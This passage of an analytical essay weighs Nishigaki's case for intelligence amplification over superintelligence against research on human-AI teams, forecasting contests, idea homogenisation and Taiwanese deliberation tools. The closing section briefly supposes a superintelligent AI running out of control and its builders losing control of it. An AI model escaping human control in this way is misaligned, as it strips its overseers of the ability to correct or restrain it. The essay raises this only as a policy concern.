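His argument from responsibility begins with free will. If chemical changes in the brain determine every decision, nobody has free will, and machines certainly don't. He also considers compatibilism, which he describes as the view that people are responsible for a choice when they could have chosen something else. An AI follows its algorithm and can't choose anything else, so it isn't responsible on this view either. This argument again depends on his claim about autonomy, because a critic could say that a brain obeying the laws of physics has no more options than a program does, and that we should hold either both or neither responsible.

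The practical worry remains despite this objection. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. A program scored the application, a clerk followed the score, a manager set the cut-off using another program's recommendation, and an outside firm trained the first program on the bank's past decisions. The clerk, the manager and the firm can each blame someone else. Yamamoto reports Nishigaki's fear that human and machine processing will become so entangled that no one can say where one ends and the other begins, and that the concept of responsibility could collapse. People on a network may not know whether they are dealing with a machine. An investor who loses money could blame instructions from an AI.

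Nishigaki thinks some people would find this useful because they could use AI to control others without being held responsible for the damage. He warns that it could become a cover for racial discrimination. Yamamoto adds that institutions already use AI to rate people's creditworthiness and likelihood of reoffending, and that a program trained on biased records can entrench the bias.

Nishigaki warns against treating machines as oracles, because an operator can secretly manipulate a machine while presenting it as a kind of person with its own judgement. He traces the singularity idea to monotheism, and calls this practice a skilful form of religious rule for the twenty-first century. Better machines would make it easier, because the more often a system is right, the less reason people have to check it and the harder it is to notice tampering.

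It is less clear that any of this supports amplification. A government could make operators liable for what their systems do, much as owners are liable for their dogs, without limiting how capable the systems become. An amplifier also mixes human and machine judgement more closely than a machine that works alone. If that mixing is the danger, Nishigaki's remedy could make it worse, unless the amplifier keeps a clear record of what the person decided and what the machine contributed.

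### What an amplifier would do for a group

*AI Genron* ends by giving engineers a direction more than a design. Yamamoto fully agrees with the call for an Intelligence Amplifier but says that researchers still have to work out how to use and introduce one. Yamamoto's summary doesn't mention collective intelligence. Readers have to infer what the machine would do for a group by combining the book with the JST dialogue, where Nishigaki hopes that people will settle standards by discussion and algorithms will apply them.

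The three kinds of information suggest how to divide the work. Residents know what smoke, noise and lorries mean for their lives, and the computer processes the signs. Suppose the city is choosing between two sites for its waste plant. Site A would cost the city 10 units a year and do 6 units of harm to the nearest households. Site B would cost 14 and do only 1 unit of harm. If w is the weight that harm to the neighbours gets, the totals are:

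A = 10 + 6w, B = 14 + w

A and B are equal when w is 0.8, with A better below that and B better above it. A computer can find this figure at once, and can do the same for fifty sites and a dozen kinds of harm, but it can't work out from the equations whether the weight given to a neighbour's lost sleep against the city's money should be above or below 0.8. In Nishigaki's scheme the residents settle that openly, so everyone knows who is responsible for the choice.

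The machine's influence is harder to see when it processes text. If 3,000 residents send in objections, software could translate them and group those that make the same point. An objection from a resident whose son has asthma might then become one of 212 entries under "health". A chapter of 『未来技術の倫理』 (The Ethics of Future Technology), which starts from the same neocybernetic theories, warns of this sort of harm. It argues that AI is not built into anyone's psyche, but that when it mediates between people it can distort a society's autonomy and lead to the exclusion of some of its members.

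Showing everybody all 3,000 letters would not be much better. *AI Genron* draws on an idea from speculative realism, Meillassoux's school, that a living thing survives by selecting what matters to it and shutting out the rest. It can die of indifference or by widening its interests until it dissolves, and Nishigaki reads this as a stern warning about the future AI will open up. An amplifier that increases people's power to live therefore has to leave things out, and whoever decides what to leave out has some of the power that Nishigaki fears in the operator's hands. A city could limit that power by letting any resident open the "health" group and read its letters, and by putting a named official in charge of the grouping.

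## Can people supported by computers do what superintelligence is meant to do?

Nishigaki treats amplification and superintelligence as rival goals, but Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the singularity, thought amplification was one way to reach superintelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and in only one does a computer become superintelligent by itself. In the others, biologists could improve the human brain, people could become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or large networks could "wake up" together with their users. He thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI", because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing human intelligence.

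Vinge's suggested projects included chess tournaments for human-computer teams and office networks that would let a group work as a "combination organism". He limited the office idea to working teams because in a political meeting the software would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Nishigaki has the same worry about the people who operate the machine. Vinge also hoped that IA would prove clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he couldn't show it.

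In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the overlap explicit by defining a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance in many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". This standard is relative to the present, and Bostrom says that today's humanity could count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, he expects collectives to be best at tasks that people can split up and work on in parallel. He contrasts them with "quality" superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Any form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. According to an earlier guide in the series, *SRG 4*, he thinks most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in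 the end. This is awkward for Nishigaki, because a group of engineers with good computer support would also be better at building the machine superintelligence he doesn't want.

Nishigaki's proposal must therefore differ from machine superintelligence in leaving judgement and responsibility with people, not in limiting intelligence. Eight billion people with excellent computers could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still be what Nishigaki wants, provided they decide what counts as a good outcome and answer for the result. A network in which people only click "approve" would fail his test even if it were far from superintelligent. How much is lost by keeping judgement and responsibility with people depends on what the people in the system contribute.

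### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on this question, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

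In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The corresponding figures in the 2024 analysis were 0.64 and 0.23.

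Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The newest models are probably missing because peer review takes time. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap showed the same pattern. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this is a correlation.

It is fairly easy to see why synergy is rare. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right. If the team always accepts an answer on which both agree, it beats the AI only when

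P(person right, AI wrong, final right) > P(person wrong, AI right, final wrong)

Suppose a doctor and a program read 100 scans. Both are right on 70, only the program is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 5, and both are wrong on the other 5. The doctor alone scores 75 and the program 90. If she correctly overrules the program on 4 of the 5 scans that only she read correctly, but wrongly overrules it on 5 of the 20 that only it read correctly, the team scores 70 + 4 + 15 = 89. This is much better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the program alone. As programs improve, they leave fewer errors for her to catch. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage can gradually make people less willing to correct it.

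The order in which people and AI make their judgements also affects accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the usual method, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, which covered over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes, and its overall advantage was 4.45 percentage points. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice only 34 percent of the time, whereas the tie-breaker sided with it 71 percent of the time. The tie-breaker was much worse at rejecting bad advice, but the method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

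The researchers simulated these teams by recombining people's recorded answers, so nobody actually worked this way. Depending on the dataset, 22 to 49 percent of cases required a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, reports that it was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. I expect Nishigaki's worry about responsibility to be easier to address here than with ordinary AI advice, because there is a record of what each person thought before the machine could influence them.

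People may also get better at working with AI through practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies from the 2024 review and finds that most never told participants whether their answers were right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they got explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the average result across the studies understates what trained teams could do.

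### Crowds against machines in forecasting

Forecasting is the closest thing to a fair contest between a human crowd and AI, because nobody can look up the answer in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a draw and down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding weaker members hurts a crowd of machines as well.

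The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct and the institute lists the same caveat.

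The benchmark also draws on a bigger human crowd, because some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. Some traders may use AI, so the price isn't purely human, but such a market is a good example of people and computers pooling information.

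Adding a person to a strong model doesn't reliably help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave a worse result than the model alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) finds that people who used AI to check a forecast they had already made had an average error of 31.7, significantly worse than people without AI. Nine other AI users had an average error of 3.8, against 4.6 for the best models, but that difference was not statistically significant. These nine scored higher on intellectual humility than the other AI users, while cognitive ability did not predict who did well. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that a person who checks the machine's work is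 automatically a safeguard.

### Does everyone end up with the same ideas?

By Page's theorem, a crowd can become less accurate even as its members become more accurate, if their errors become more alike. AI assistance could have this effect. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT produced individually more creative ideas. Other researchers re-analysed the results and found that, in the most extreme case, a toy-design task, only 6 percent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100 percent of the ideas from people working without it. The review also covers a study of 52,000 chess players, who improved with AI feedback while their opening moves became more alike.

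*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI's ideas were less varied in all five, though the gap ranged from small to very large. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that when all users have the same AI, variety falls as more people adopt it, even though each person's work improves and takes less effort. Each user therefore has a good reason to keep using the AI, even as the group's ideas become less varied. If 3,000 residents ask one chatbot to draft their objections to the waste plant, the city may get 3,000 well-written letters about traffic and none about the boy with asthma.

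Better design can prevent some of this. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an AI that asked people questions left their ideas more varied than before. An AI that made suggestions narrowed the ideas in one experiment but not in a second. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites older research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected, which kept them from settling on one answer too soon. An amplifier for Nishigaki's purposes should probably ask the resident what worries her before it suggests any wording.

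### Deliberation with computers

Taiwan has gone furthest in trying this with real policy. Its vTaiwan project uses Polis, a program where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's, but can't reply directly. The program groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support. Roughly, it multiplies the share who agree in each group. Suppose 90 percent of a group of 900 agree with a statement, but only 10 percent of a group of 100 do. The statement has 82 percent support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 70 percent support in both groups ranks higher, with a score of 0.49. This is one way to stop a large total from outweighing the households next door, although people had to choose that formula too.

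In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis to discuss Uber, and the government later made rules for app-based taxis with licensed drivers. The following year about 450 people discussed online alcohol sales, which led to recommendations for a draft law. The government didn't have to follow the results. In 2024 officials texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers about fraudulent online adverts, and about 450 people discussed the problem in small online groups with help from AI. They strongly favoured holding platforms responsible for such adverts, and Taiwan passed a law to that effect the same year. Random selection makes the 2024 discussion a better test than an open website, which attracts people who already care about the subject.

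In Japan, "broad listening" means using AI to group and summarize large numbers of written opinions. The engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used it to revise his manifesto during the campaign. He came fifth with about 150,000 votes. Tokyo's government later used the method to collect views on its long-term strategy. Broad listening is closer to consultation than to the dialogue Nishigaki describes, because participants don't have to answer one another.

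A Google DeepMind experiment, reported by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in 2024, came closer to a dialogue. An AI mediator read participants' separate opinions, drafted a group statement and revised it after their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. They still judged the drafts, but the experiment measured only how far they agreed.

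### Three neighbouring positions

The economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies and other collective systems. Nishigaki would presumably welcome the emphasis on what people can do together, but he would have more trouble with the examples. A market can ruin a town without anyone having decided to do it, so if responsibility is what matters, a market isn't a model to follow, even if it is superintelligent.

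Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, reads AGI as "Augmented Group Intelligence". Of the three, this is the closest to Nishigaki's proposal, because Tang thinks computers should improve the group. Nishigaki argues from a theory of living things, but Tang argues largely from institutions that people have tried, so one can accept Taiwan's methods and still think that a machine could have a mind.

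Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of the singularity as "a single, titanic mind". They expect intelligence to grow out of societies of people and AI agents, as it previously grew out of language, writing and bureaucracy. They cite Weyl and Tang's book *Plurality* (2024) for this model, and say that "humans remain in the loop". Nishigaki could agree with this much, but they also expect that "most of those minds will be non-biological", and he denies that a machine is such a mind. Their society looks much like the network of cloud AIs that he argued against in *AI Genron*, with people added.

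They disagree most sharply over responsibility. Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents modelled on courts, where "judge" and "jury" are roles that work regardless of who fills them. They suggest that governments use AI systems to check other AI systems. For Nishigaki it matters who fills the role, because a machine can't be responsible for a verdict. Evans and colleagues would reply that people can't audit billions of agents by hand, and he doesn't seem to have an answer to that.

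### What if someone builds it anyway?

Even if Nishigaki is right about what engineers should build, others choosing IA would not stop a company or country from building a superintelligence. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected the same pressure to defeat safety rules, since a machine with strict enough rules would be less capable than one without them. Evidence on human-AI teams strengthens his argument. Where the AI alone is better, keeping a person in the decision can reduce accuracy, and a rival who doesn't care about responsibility can leave the person out.

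One reply is that amplification was never meant to stop a rival by itself. People who can deliberate well are better able to agree on limits, notice when somebody breaks them and decide how to respond. Taiwan's law on fraudulent adverts is a small example of how a discussion can lead to a rule that binds companies that took no part in the discussion. But that law applies within one country, and a limit on superintelligence would have to bind governments that have strong reasons to cheat. Vinge's argument also assumes that rivals want the most capable machine whatever the risk. They have a reason of their own to hold back, but only if they believe they would lose control of it.

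Nishigaki doesn't appear to offer a policy that answers the objection. He relies on engineers to choose amplification and to think through AI's dangers, but engineers elsewhere are free to do neither. His belief that machines can't truly surpass us may explain why he gives the race so little attention. But he also fears an AI that runs out of control, and to prevent that he would need some way to restrain people who don't share his goal.
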